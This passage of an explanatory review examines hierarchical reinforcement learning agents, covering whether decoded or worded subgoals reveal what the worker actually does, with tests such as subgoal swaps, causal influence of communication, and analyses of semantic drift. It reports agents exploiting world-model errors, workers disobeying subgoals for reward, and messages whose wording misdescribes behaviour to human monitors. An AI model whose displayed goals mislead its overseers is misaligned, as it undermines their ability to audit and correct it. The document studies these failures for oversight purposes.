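Hafner and colleagues trained the image decoder to reproduce camera images, with an error summed over pixels. The decoder could blur or omit a key that covers a few pixels without adding much to that error, even if the worker's next move depended on the key. They also trained the decoder on states from the agent's experience, whereas g comes from the goal decoder and only approximates such states. If the manager picks a code that corresponds to no real situation, the image decoder still produces an image, which may look like a familiar scene.

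A more basic difficulty is that a goal in Director is an entire state. A reader who sees a picture of the agent at dusk, beside a tree and with three pieces of wood, can't tell whether the wood, the tree or the dusk matters. Hafner and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that masks would let the manager specify only the currently relevant parts of the state.

Director's reward may already let the manager do some of this. In the two-number example, the goal (5, 0) gives a reward of 0.6 at both (3, 0) and (3, 4). As long as the state vector is no longer than the goal vector, the worker can let the second number vary without losing reward. Hafner and colleagues suspect that goals exploit this property, because a reward based on plain distance, which lacks it, worked much worse. The image decoder treats the 0 as a value like any other and turns it into some definite feature, so the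 picture can't show that any value would do.

In another DMLab task, for example, the agent has to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The goal pictures show balloons in front of textured walls, and the worker reached the balloons whatever the textures were. According to Hafner and colleagues, the worker had learned to focus on the parts of a goal that it could achieve. This is plausible, but then some of what the picture showed didn't affect the worker's success. The researchers found out which part by watching the worker, and they couldn't have learned it from the picture alone.

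The picture may also omit important parts of the goal. The vector s can contain velocities, which a still image can't show. Hafner and colleagues think the Walker goals probably include a high forward speed as well as the leaning pose. For a simulated humanoid, the decoded goals show an extended pose with open arms, and the worker responds with energetic jumps forward. Describing that goal as "spread your arms" would match the picture but miss the jumping. In the ant maze, the agent's inputs include the state of its joints, which the decoded camera image also omits.

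Under the heading of societal impact, Hafner and colleagues write that goals decoded into pictures provide "some transparency" and may help people audit failures afterwards. They add that a human or automated observer monitoring the goals might sometimes be able to intervene.

Pictures of subgoals are probably most useful for auditing. An auditor who finds a picture of a forbidden area has a good reason to investigate, even if the picture is incomplete. A harmless-looking picture is weaker evidence that a goal is safe, because a dangerous goal could differ from a safe one only in speed, which the picture may not show. A person would find it difficult to intervene live, because the ant robot acts 50 times a second and gets a new goal every eight actions, or 0.16 seconds.

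### Later agents with hierarchical world models

One way to tie the readout more closely to the worker is to base the worker's reward on it. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) describes an agent whose upper level proposes goals in the form of lower-level states, much as in Director. The paper compares rewarding the worker for bringing its internal state closer to the goal vector with rewarding it for bringing its decoded observations closer to the decoded goal. The observations in these tasks were short lists of numbers, such as positions and joint angles, so the readout was also a list of numbers.

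Rewarding the worker on decoded observations led to slightly faster learning in two navigation tasks and with a two-jointed arm. This reward trained the worker to match the same numbers that a person would read off the goal. With HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, rewarding the worker on internal states gave the best results. Schiewer and colleagues suspect that the decoded observations were too imprecise to guide the worker in this harder task. This is unfortunate for readability, because HalfCheetah's decoded observations would have included velocities, which Director's pictures of Walker could not show.

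Schiewer and colleagues also found a case where a readable goal would hide a mistake. In a simple navigation task, the agent received a reward of 1 for entering a target region, which ended the episode. The agent headed efficiently for the region and then jittered around its edge. In simulation, the upper level sometimes collected the reward several times without the episode ending, which can't happen in the real task. They concluded that the upper level was probably exploiting errors in its world model near the border. Such goals would look sensible if read as positions, because they lie close to the target.

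*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by researchers at Meta and several universities, replaces the learned manager and worker with two searches. The upper search looks for a sequence of large moves that its world model predicts will end at the goal image, and the first predicted state becomes the subgoal. The lower search looks for arm movements whose predicted result is closest to that subgoal. A real robot arm using this method picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70 percent of trials, compared with 0 percent for the same planner without subgoals.

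The images of these subgoals are less closely tied to the robot's decisions than Director's were. In Director, the reconstruction error helps shape the vector s, so the vector has to contain much of what the pictures show. The Meta researchers trained their image decoder separately, on top of a frozen image encoder, and used it only for illustration, so the robot would have had the same subgoals without it. For a maze task, they used a small network that outputs the x and y position, so a viewer sees a path but nothing else the subgoal may contain.

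Their pictures include failed episodes. Even so, a clear picture of a subgoal is poor evidence that the robot can carry it out. One of their experiments varied how many numbers the upper search could use to describe a large move. With few numbers, the predicted subgoals were noisier and the images blurrier, but the images often still showed when the gripper touched something or which way it was moving. With many numbers, the subgoals became harder for the lower search to reach, and four numbers worked best on the robot arm.

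Work from October 2026 continues this approach. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) trains a small network to propose the subgoals in place of the upper search. The network raised the success rate by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated benchmarks, and planning was faster. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) reports "high-quality vision-based subgoal generation" and better performance than earlier systems. Success rates and image quality cannot establish which parts of a pictured subgoal the lower level acts on.

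The Meta researchers also ran a test in the opposite direction, from picture to subgoal. For each of ten pairs of start and goal positions, they prepared an image of the gripper grasping the object. They gave this image to the planner that had no subgoals of its own, as a state to reach before the final goal. Its success rate rose from 0 to 80 percent with the cup, and by the same amount with a box. A person supplied the picture and the encoder turned it into the vector that the planner used, so a different picture would have given the arm a different target.

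## Whether the subgoal controls the action

A worker that ignores its subgoals can still act in line with them at every step, because the manager and the worker usually respond to the same state. A match between subgoal and action therefore doesn't show that the subgoal controls the action.

Suppose that half the episodes in the seven-square room start without the key and half with it, always on the middle square. The manager emits KEY in the first case and DOOR in the second, and the worker's opening step matches the subgoal 95 percent of the time. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells an observer about another. For a subgoal g and an action a it is

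I(g; a) = Σ p(g, a) · log₂ [ p(g, a) / (p(g) · p(a)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs. KEY with a step left and DOOR with a step right each have a probability of 0.475, and the two mismatched pairs have 0.025 each. Both subgoals and both directions are equally common, so

I(g; a) = 0.95 · log₂(0.475 / 0.25) + 0.05 · log₂(0.025 / 0.25) ≈ 0.71 bits

A value of 0.71 bits, out of a maximum of 1, does not show that the subgoal guides the worker, though an observer would probably take it as a sign that it does. A worker that reads only the state and makes a mistake on one step in twenty produces exactly this value, and so does a worker that reads only the subgoal and makes mistakes as often.

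An experimenter can distinguish a worker that reads the state from one that reads the subgoal by overriding the manager and tossing a coin at each start to choose between KEY and DOOR. If the worker reads the state, its destination still depends on the state, and the mutual information drops to 0 bits. If it reads the subgoal, it goes to whichever target the coin toss selected, and the mutual information stays at 0.71 bits.

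### Signalling and listening

Researchers who train agents to communicate with each other have run into the same problem. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent is signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and the receiver is listening if the message changes its behaviour. A manager whose subgoals vary with the state is therefore signalling even if the worker ignores them. Most measures in use in 2019 detected only signalling.

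To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC. For a worker in state s it is

CIC(s) = Σ_g Σ_a p(g) · p(a | s, g) · log₂ [ p(a | s, g) / p(a | s) ]

Here p(a | s, g) is the probability of action a when the experimenter sets the subgoal to g, and p(a | s) is the average of these probabilities over the subgoals, weighted by p(g). The experimenter then averages CIC over many states. CIC is also mutual information, but the state stays fixed while the subgoal changes, so the state can't be what makes the subgoal and action agree.

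Working state by state also avoids the opposite mistake, which is to miss control that exists. Suppose the key and the door swap ends at random between episodes. An obedient worker then goes left on KEY half the time and right the other half. Pooled over all episodes, the mutual information between subgoal and direction is 0, even though the subgoal determines the direction in each state. Lowe and colleagues make this objection to an earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, which pools in this way.

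In its original version, CIC weights each message by p(g), the probability that the sender would send it in that state. If a manager always emits KEY in a given state, KEY gets all the weight and CIC is 0, even if the worker is perfectly obedient. Subgoals should therefore be weighted equally for a manager and worker, as in the coin toss. With equal weights, a worker that follows the subgoal on half its steps and the state on the other half, and slips as often as before, scores about 0.21 bits. That is less than a third of the obedient worker's 0.71 bits, so the score isn't the percentage of steps the subgoal controls.

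### Messages that nobody used

In the experiments, two agents played a game in which each picked an action and a payoff table determined both rewards. The table changed at random every round. Both agents could see it, and they exchanged messages before acting. With two actions to choose from, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action averaged 0.202 nats (about 0.29 bits), compared with about 0.001 nats for random messages. One agent's messages looked like clear announcements of its next move.

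The announcements had almost no effect on the other agent. An ignored message should score 0 under the formula, but the published CIC values start from the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, which is 1.386 for four messages. The average was 1.408, 0.022 above that floor, and in 89 percent of games the value was within 2 percent of it. With eight actions and ten messages, the average equaled the corresponding floor to three decimal places.

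Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. An agent's messages could no longer influence anything, but they still carried as much information about its next action (0.198). This happened because each agent computed its action and its message from the same hidden layer, and learning to act had grouped that layer's activations by action. Even a message output that received no training carried some information about the action (0.171). When the researchers used a separate network to compute messages, the figure fell to 0.028.

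The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages. A separate network predicted the other agent's move about as well without the message, because the payoff tables already contained most of the information. A worker that sees the whole state likewise has little to gain from using its subgoals. In FeUdal Networks, the manager and worker also process the screen through the same module, so goals and actions might agree to some extent even if the worker ignored the goals. Separate networks would remove this link, but goals and actions would still both depend on the state.

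### Testing the worker

The most direct test is to change the subgoal and keep the scene the same. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction. The instruction serves as the subgoal, but a person writes it instead of a manager, and the policies learned from demonstrations instead of rewards. The paper keeps the scenes of LIBERO, a standard simulated benchmark, and mostly changes only the instruction, for example by asking for an object that had been part of the background. It also tests the original tasks without an instruction. The table gives average success rates in percent.

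| Policy | Original instruction | No instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The policies mostly carried on with the old task. Some failures must reflect a lack of skill, since the policies had little or no practice at the new tasks. But when Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene in one set of tasks, average success under the same new instructions doubled from 20 to 40 percent. The old object had been drawing the policies away from new tasks they could sometimes do.

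A second test holds the subgoal fixed while the situation changes. In the seven-square room, an experimenter could keep KEY active after the agent has picked up the key. A worker that follows the subgoal would stay by the left-hand wall, while one that relies on the state would head for the door. Vezhnevets and colleagues ran a similar test on FeUdal Networks in Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. They drew a random goal, fed it to the worker continuously and mapped where the submarine went. Different goals kept it in different parts of the screen. This is good evidence that the worker responds to its goals, but it doesn't show how much the goals determine its actions in ordinary play, when the manager picks them.

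Replacing the subgoal with noise shows whether its content matters. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) applies this test to DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes out reasoning before it moves. The policy succeeded about equally often with corrected reasoning (89 percent of trials), gibberish (90 percent) and no reasoning (91 percent). Its actions did change, however, with a disagreement rate of 22.2 percent for gibberish and 18.6 percent for no reasoning. The text influenced the movements but gave little control over them, because correcting it didn't reliably produce the intended change.

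The effect of removing the goal altogether is harder to interpret. Without an instruction, π0's success fell from 94.2 to 18.5 percent. When given a new instruction, it completed the old task far more often than the new one. The two tests used different tasks, but the results suggest that a policy can need an instruction to work even when its actions depend little on which instruction it gets. In the part of LIBERO where the scene is always the same and only the instruction distinguishes the tasks, none of the three policies succeeded in much more than 10 percent of trials without an instruction.

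The last test removes the worker's view of the state, or the part of it that would let the worker choose its own target. This restriction works better when it is built into the agent from the start than when it is imposed after training, because a trained worker may fail only because it is missing an input it has always had. *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (2016) describes a simulated walker whose lower level receives information only about the walker's own body. The upper level receives all the observations, and task information can reach the lower level only through the signal the upper level sends.

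Even then, a worker may be able to choose the right action without using the subgoal. Suppose the worker in the seven-square room sees its position but not whether it holds the key. On the nine-step route it receives both subgoals on squares 2, 3 and 4, so it has to use the subgoal there. On squares 1, 5 and 6 it only ever receives DOOR, so it can learn to step right whatever the subgoal is. An experimenter who swapped the subgoal only on square 5 might therefore conclude that the worker never uses it, while one who swapped it only on square 3 might conclude that it always does.

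A single swap is also weak evidence when there are many possible subgoals. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, count how many alternative messages would change the receiver's action. If subgoals are squares, a worker on square 4 steps left whether its subgoal is square 1 or square 2, so swapping those two doesn't change its next step. The swap does change where the worker stops, but an experimenter has to watch several steps to see that.

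### Swaps that mislead

A neural network can behave erratically when it receives an input unlike those it trained on. If an experimenter replaces the subgoal with a vector of zeros and the agent performs worse, the zeros may have disrupted the network without removing anything it was using. Lowe and colleagues warn against concluding from such a drop in performance that messages between agents were useful. But their formal definition of listening compares the receiver's behaviour under a real message with its behaviour under a zero vector, so a receiver would count as listening even if the zeros had only disrupted its network. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that a drop in success after removing a communication channel might only mean that the channel's extra network capacity had helped the agents learn.

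A familiar subgoal can also cause problems if it is given in an unfamiliar situation or if the worker can't reach it. Suppose an experimenter gives a walking robot a subgoal on the far side of a wall, and it heads somewhere else. It may still have been trying to reach that point. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) tests for unreachable subgoals during training. The upper level sometimes proposes a subgoal that the lower level, or worker, pursues without exploratory noise. If the worker doesn't reach it within a set number of actions, the upper level gets a penalty. An experimenter could run the same test beforehand and swap in only subgoals that the worker can reach.

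Some results of a swap are therefore more informative than others. If the worker goes to the swapped target and stops there, disruption from the swap is an unlikely explanation, because a disrupted network could end up in many other places. If the worker does something odd, the experimenter learns little. If it still goes to the original target, as the robot policies often did, it is probably getting its target from somewhere other than the subgoal.

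Training can make the tests more trustworthy if it includes the conditions that the experimenter will later create. Madsen and colleagues hide parts of the text while training their language model, so that a missing word is a normal input. In FeUdal Networks, the manager occasionally emits a random goal, which makes the random goals in the Seaquest test less unfamiliar to the worker. But this training may also make the worker more likely to follow its subgoals. If researchers retrain a worker with random subgoals before testing it, the result describes the retrained worker, not the original.

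### What makes a worker ignore its subgoal

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) has a short derivation, made for robot policies, that explains why a bypass is so easy to learn. In the notation used here,

I(a; g | s) ≤ H(g | s)

Once the state is known, the subgoal can't add more information about the right action than the uncertainty that remains about the subgoal. So if the state nearly determines the subgoal, the subgoal adds almost nothing, and a policy that ignores it does almost as well in training.

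In the seven-square room, the state determines the subgoal completely, so both sides are 0. Hiding the task reward from the worker, as in the feudal approach, therefore doesn't ensure that the worker uses its subgoals. Even if it is rewarded only for reaching them, it can ignore them and use the state to reach the same places and collect the same rewards. Ignoring the subgoal reduces the worker's reward only when the worker can't predict the subgoal, for example because the manager is still experimenting or has information that the worker lacks.

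Rewarding the worker for the task adds an incentive to disobey the manager. Suppose the manager wrongly emits DOOR at the start and never changes it. The worker earns 1 for opening the door and a one-time bonus b for reaching the subgoal. If it obeys, it reaches the door on the third step, goes back for the key and opens the door on the fifteenth. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 0.81b + 0.23. If it fetches the key first, it earns both rewards on the ninth step, worth 0.43(1 + b). Disobeying has the higher value whenever b is below about 0.53. With b = 0.2, the values are 0.39 for obeying and 0.52 for disobeying. The disobedient worker is better at the task, but for the first three steps the display shows DOOR while the worker is heading for the key.

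Vezhnevets and colleagues pay their worker both rewards, but they also tried to build the goal into the arithmetic. The worker computes a table of numbers U from what it observes, and the network multiplies U by a vector w made from the manager's recent goals:

π = softmax(U · w)

Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The conversion from goals to w has no constant term, so w can't keep the same non-zero value regardless of the goals. The paper concludes that the goal "always influences the final policy", but that influence may not extend to which action is most likely. Suppose the conversion keeps only one component of the goals, and that component is always positive. Then w always points the same way and only its length varies. A longer w makes the highest-scoring action more probable, but U alone determines which action that is.

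Other researchers try to strengthen the goal's effect directly. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction, a₁, and one without it, a₀, and then exaggerate the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

With ω above 1, the instruction influences the action more than it did in the original policy. Using a separately trained network for a₀ raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2 to 21.7 percent, but it still completed the old task 36.2 percent of the time. *LangForce* (2026) builds a similar contrast into training and reports better results in ambiguous scenes. It recommends testing whether policies use the instruction, as well as whether they succeed.

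### When options collapse

When learned options collapse so that the manager picks a new one at every step, the manager's choice may completely control the action, but "option 3" is then only another name for "left". Swapping options would produce a high CIC, but the viewer would learn nothing about where the agent was heading. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes another failure, in which several options become nearly identical and swapping one for another changes little.

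Liu and Jing (2026) show in *When Do Options Help?* why options trained on the task reward tend to get shorter. The training pushes an option to stop unless continuing is worth more than the best available option. Continuing can never be worth more than that, because the current option is one of those available. If the stopping rule and the manager use the same estimates, every option stops after one step. The usual remedy is to penalize the agent for switching, but Klissarov and colleagues note that the penalty has to be chosen for each environment, and they regard a general solution as an open problem.

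Agents in a four-room maze do better when they have more options, and researchers had taken this as evidence for options. Liu and Jing also re-examined this result, measuring the expected number of steps to the goal, capped at 1,000. Going from one option to eight cut this number from 962.5 to 117.4. When they forced every option to stop after each step, so that none could pursue anything for longer than one move, the improvement was nearly the same, from 963.2 to 122.5.

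Having more options helped by providing redundancy. A typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59 percent of states, because it committed to the first action that looked good and then stopped exploring. Adding options didn't improve any of them, but in one version of the maze, the chance that all of them were wrong in the same state fell from 59 percent with one option to 4 percent with eight. When the researchers made the options explore during training, a single option needed only 36.5 steps, while eight needed 85.0. In the original agent, then, the manager's choice could matter a great deal, because it could pick an option that worked or one that didn't. But a viewer who took "option 3" to mean "heading for the doorway" would have misread the choice, because the manager was in effect finding an option that worked.

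### Whether success shows that subgoals do the work

If an agent with subgoals succeeds where an agent without them fails, that does not by itself show that the subgoals are guiding it. Nachum and colleagues tested the reasoning behind this inference in their 2019 study of HIRO. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target in one of two layouts. The manager's subgoals were changes in position.

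HIRO's manager normally chooses a subgoal every ten steps. This interval sets both how long each subgoal lasts while the agent gathers experience and how long a stretch of experience the manager learns from. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. In the corridor and the obstacle task, learning from stretches longer than one step was crucial, but lengthening them further brought no consistent gain. Longer-lasting subgoals tended to help in every task except the corridor. Even when the subgoal changed at every step, the agent often made some progress, so how long subgoals last can't account for all of HIRO's advantage over ordinary agents.

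The "shadow" agent had come close to HIRO's results without a manager, but it learned from HIRO's experience. The researchers then removed that experience and tried two simpler ways of exploring, neither of which had a manager choosing subgoals. The first alternated between an agent that pursued the task reward and an agent that walked to random places, and it matched the hierarchy on every task except the harder block-pushing one. The second trained five agents on the task reward and switched among them at random, and it matched the hierarchy on every task except pushing the obstacle.

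An agent's success on these tasks doesn't show that its subgoals control its actions, because the tasks don't require a manager even during training. Nachum and colleagues didn't test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer what it has learned to new tasks.

HIRO's worker probably does follow its subgoals to a large extent, because it never receives the task reward and was trained on whatever subgoals a changing manager gave it. Another agent can reach the target without subgoals, but that doesn't show that HIRO's subgoals have no effect on how it gets there. Success rates can't settle whether the worker follows its subgoals, but giving the trained robot a displacement to the left when its manager outputs one to the right, and seeing which way it walks, could.

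An agent's success is better evidence of whether a goal controls its actions when the experimenter supplies a bad goal. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied 21,120 runs of programming agents built on four language models, under eight variations of the plan they received. The standard plan helped, and a poor plan did more harm than having none, so the plan must have affected what the agents did. They may have carried out its bad steps or merely been distracted by the text, and only comparing their steps with the plan can show which. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete. An agent that follows such a routine when given a different plan is bypassing the plan, like the worker that goes for the key whatever its subgoal.

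## Whether subgoals written in words keep their ordinary meaning

Training can change how a worker responds to a subgoal written in words. If the manager sends the worker the sentence "fetch the key", a viewer can read it without a separate readout, but the screen will show the same words even if the worker has learned to do something else in response.

The sentences in a latent language policy are called "latent" because they are only an intermediate step between the agent's observations and its actions in a task without language, such as a strategy game. Language lets the manager combine familiar words into goals that no designer listed. But the sentences are just arbitrary strings unless the agent learns at some point how people use the words.

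Some agents learn only from people. In *Skill Induction and Planning with Latent Language*, Sharma, Torralba and Andreas (2021) trained a simulated household agent to imitate demonstrations, only 10 percent of which came with human descriptions of their steps. Training alternated between dividing the demonstrations into steps, describing the steps that had no description, and fitting the manager and worker to the result. Training used no task reward, so the agent couldn't gain anything by using a word in an unusual way. But an agent that only imitates people will also copy their mistakes. To do better, researchers train the manager and worker together on task reward, which can change what the words mean.

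Semantic drift, in which a subgoal's words lose their ordinary meaning, is a different fault from ignoring the subgoal. The drifted subgoal still controls the worker's actions, but its wording describes them falsely. If an experimenter swaps one message for another, the worker changes course and so passes the test of positive listening, but it may not go to the place named in the new message.

### Why the reward doesn't protect the words

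Task reward depends on the state and the action, not on the message in between. If the manager and worker in the seven-square room both swap the meanings of KEY and DOOR, the agent makes the same moves and earns the same reward. The same holds for any other reshuffling of the messages that both adopt, so the reward does not favor the ordinary meanings.

Lazaridou and Baroni report that agents that start with no language and learn only from reward develop a code that is just sufficient for the task. In one game, a sender saw two photographs and sent a symbol to tell a receiver which one to pick. The training photographs showed about 500 kinds of object, but the symbols probably referred to shallow visual properties, such as which picture was brighter, rather than to categories like "dog" or "car". The agents did nearly as well when experimenters replaced the photographs with random noise.

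Training on human examples first gives the ordinary meanings a head start, which may or may not be enough.

### A game in which two words swap meanings

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, used a game simple enough to solve exactly to work out when the head start is sufficient. The manager sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The worker sees only the message and pushes a button. The pair earns 1 if the worker pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

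Each agent has one adjustable number. Let p be the probability that the manager names the right button, and q the worker's compliance, which is the probability that it pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if the manager names the right button and the worker obeys, or if the manager names the wrong one and the worker disobeys. The expected reward is therefore

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q leaves J unchanged, which is the reshuffling problem in miniature.

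Learning moves each number in the direction that raises J, at a speed proportional to the slope. The slopes are 2q − 1 for the manager and 2p − 1 for the worker. Jacob and colleagues use half of J, which only makes the learning slower. In their time units,

dp/dt = q − ½

dq/dt = p − ½

If the worker usually obeys, the manager earns more by naming the right button more often. If the manager usually names the wrong button, the worker earns more by disobeying. Adding the two equations shows which adjustment wins:

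d(p + q − 1)/dt = p + q − 1

The quantity p + q − 1 therefore grows exponentially and never changes sign. If p + q starts above 1, p and q both end at 1 and the words keep their meanings. If it starts below 1, both end at 0. The manager then always names the wrong button and the worker always pushes the other one, so the pair never fails.

Suppose the worker starts at 0.6 and the manager at 0.3. Subtracting the equations shows that q − p shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ, and combining the two results gives

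q = 0.5 + 0.15e⁻ᵗ − 0.05eᵗ

p = 0.5 − 0.15e⁻ᵗ − 0.05eᵗ

until one of the probabilities reaches 0.

| Time t | Manager names the right button (p) | Worker pushes the button named (q) | Expected reward (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The worker's compliance falls below one half at about t = 0.55. From then on, the worker usually pushes the blue button when told to "push red". The reward rises the whole time, so someone watching only the score would see steady progress.

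A worker that starts above one half can reverse only if its manager starts below one half. Because p measures how often the manager asks for the rewarded action, a manager that uses every word correctly but has a bad strategy also has a low p. Its worker can get more reward by learning to do something other than what the words mean.

### Sharing one worker between tasks

Jacob and colleagues then add a second task with the payoffs reversed, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own manager, but both managers use the same worker. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two managers send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Under the ordinary meanings, those messages are right for the original task and wrong for the reversed one. The equations become

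dp₁/dt = ½(q − ½)

dp₂/dt = −½(q − ½)

dq/dt = ½(p₁ − p₂)

Suppose both managers start at 0.3 and the worker again starts at 0.6. The manager of the original task names the right button 30 percent of the time, and the manager of the reversed task does so 70 percent of the time. Whatever the worker would gain on one task by disobeying, it would lose on the other, so q doesn't move at first. But the worker obeys more often than not, so both managers earn more by naming the right button. This raises p₁ and lowers p₂, and once p₁ is larger than p₂, the worker earns more by obeying. Until a probability reaches 0 or 1,

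q = ½ + (q₀ − ½) · cosh(t/√2)

where q₀ is the worker's starting value and cosh is a function that equals 1 at t = 0 and then grows. The managers' starting value doesn't appear in the formula. Any worker that starts above one half ends at full compliance.

The protection comes from the managers' opposing tasks. Two identical managers with the same task would act like a single manager, and the meanings could reverse as before.

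The proof needs strong assumptions. The worker has only one number to adjust, so it can't keep the meaning of "push red" while losing that of "push blue". It can't bypass the messages, because it never sees the shape. The two tasks are exact opposites and count equally, and learning follows the slopes exactly, in infinitely small steps. The managers must also start out the same. If the worker starts at 0.6, the same equations preserve the meanings only if p₂ initially exceeds p₁ by less than about 0.14. If p₁ starts at 0.3 and p₂ at 0.5, for example, the worker's compliance falls to zero despite the shared training. Jacob and colleagues say the result covers only the simplest policies, and they used a larger game to test whether it carries over.

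### Swordsmen and spearmen

MiniRTS is a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. Researchers had earlier collected 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and another carried them out. Jacob and colleagues trained a manager and a worker to imitate these players, then trained both with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or draw. The manager could send only the 500 most common human instructions. This kept the sentences well formed, so only their meanings could drift. The worker also saw the state of the game, so unlike the worker in the button game, it could have bypassed the instructions.

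The researchers created several tasks by changing how much damage each type of unit does to the others. They trained some workers on one version of the game and others on three versions, with a separate manager for each version. The table gives the percentage of games won against a set of scripted opponents.

| Rules | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning, one version | Reinforcement learning, worker shared across three versions |
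|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 65.7 | 76.5 |
| Variant G | 11.6 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| Variant H | 26.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Variant J | 14.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 |

Each version received the same number of games, so the shared workers had three times as much practice in total. When the researchers gave the one-version pair three times as many games, it won 86.9 percent under the original rules.

The test for drift paired workers with managers they hadn't trained with, since a worker that has adapted to one manager's private usage should do worse with an unfamiliar one. The fairest comparison is between workers with the same total practice. With the manager that had only imitated people, the one-version worker's win rate fell from 86.9 to 59.2 percent and the shared worker's fell from 76.5 to 60.7 percent, which erased the lead of about ten points that the one-version worker had with its own manager.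 With managers trained on three other variants, the shared worker's win rate was 2.4 to 4.2 points higher than the one-version worker's.

These falls can't be due to drift alone, because the imitating manager also has a weaker strategy, and a worker can adapt to a manager's strategy as well as its words. The shared worker did at least respond to its instructions, since on one variant it won 88.3 percent of games with a competent manager and 33.2 percent with a random one.

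A more direct test compared the unit named in an instruction with the unit the worker built. The researchers sampled instructions at random and kept those that asked for a type of unit to be built. For each type named, they calculated the share of cases in which the worker built each type. The shares for mismatched units, summed over all the types named, were 2.98 for the one-version worker and 1.98 for the shared one.

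A word that always led to the wrong unit would add 1 to a worker's sum, so the sums aren't percentages. The difference between the two workers is equivalent to one completely misused word, but it is spread over the whole vocabulary. The shared worker still often built something other than the unit named. Some of those mismatches may not be drift, because the test sent instructions whether or not they suited the situation. The comparison between the workers is therefore more informative than either total.

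Some words drifted more than others. "Swordman" drifted towards meaning "spearman", and Jacob and colleagues suggest that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. When the manager asked for a swordman and the worker built a spearman by accident, the pair won a little more often, so reinforcement learning strengthened the mistake. The manager's request was clear in English but was a poor strategic choice, much like a low p in the button game.

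Sharing the worker might help because the worker is trained under altered rules. Under the original rules, neither swordsmen nor spearmen can damage dragons. In one of the training variants, swordsmen can damage them but spearmen still can't. A worker that built spearmen whenever it read "swordman" would probably lose games in that variant that it could have won.

### Comparing the remedies

A simpler remedy is to freeze the worker after it has learned from people and train only the manager. In the button game, with the worker frozen at 0.6, training raises the manager's p from 0.3 to 1, and the words keep their meanings. Freezing the manager instead doesn't work, because with p fixed at 0.3 the worker's compliance falls to zero. *Beyond Flat Policies* (2026) uses this second arrangement for a robot, with a frozen planner and a worker trained by reinforcement learning. Its training signal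 includes the planner's subgoals as well as the task reward, which may limit how far the worker can reinterpret them.

Freezing the worker limits its skill to the level of the human examples. The other remedies are meant to let both parts learn.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared several of them in tests with people. A speaker saw two clip-art scenes and described one, and a listener had to pick the scene described. The speaker corresponds to the manager and the listener to the worker. After training, people replaced the listener. The table gives success rates in percent on difficult pairs of scenes, where guessing would score 50.

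| How the speaker learned | With the listener it trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 77 | 78 |
| Task reward only | 98 | 50 |
| Captions, then task reward | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the caption model | 79 | 69 |
| Task reward and captions together | 94 | 71 |
| Frozen caption model, with reward used to choose among its captions | 83 | 86 |

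The speaker trained only on reward communicated best with its partner, but people who read its messages did no better than guessing. People understood a speaker better if it also kept training to imitate human captions, but still less well than one that had never been trained on reward. In the best method, the caption model proposed 20 captions and a separate component learned which one to send, so the caption model itself was never trained on reward.

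Lazaridou and colleagues also retrained four speakers with a frozen listener. People's success rose from 69 to 75 percent with the speaker that had the penalty and from 81 to 86 percent with one of the two caption choosers. It barely changed with the other chooser and fell from 71 to 68 percent with the speaker that kept learning from captions. Freezing the listener therefore seems helpful but not sufficient.

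Two agents can develop private meanings even for sentences written by people. In a further test, the speaker could send only captions that people had written for the target scene. As the researchers let reward training change more of both agents, the trained listener's success rose from 88 to 96 percent, while human listeners' success fell from 92 to 88. In one case the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene, perhaps because the two agents used the sentence to mean a yellow hat or a darker picture. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift. It could still occur when a manager is restricted to 500 human instructions, as in MiniRTS.

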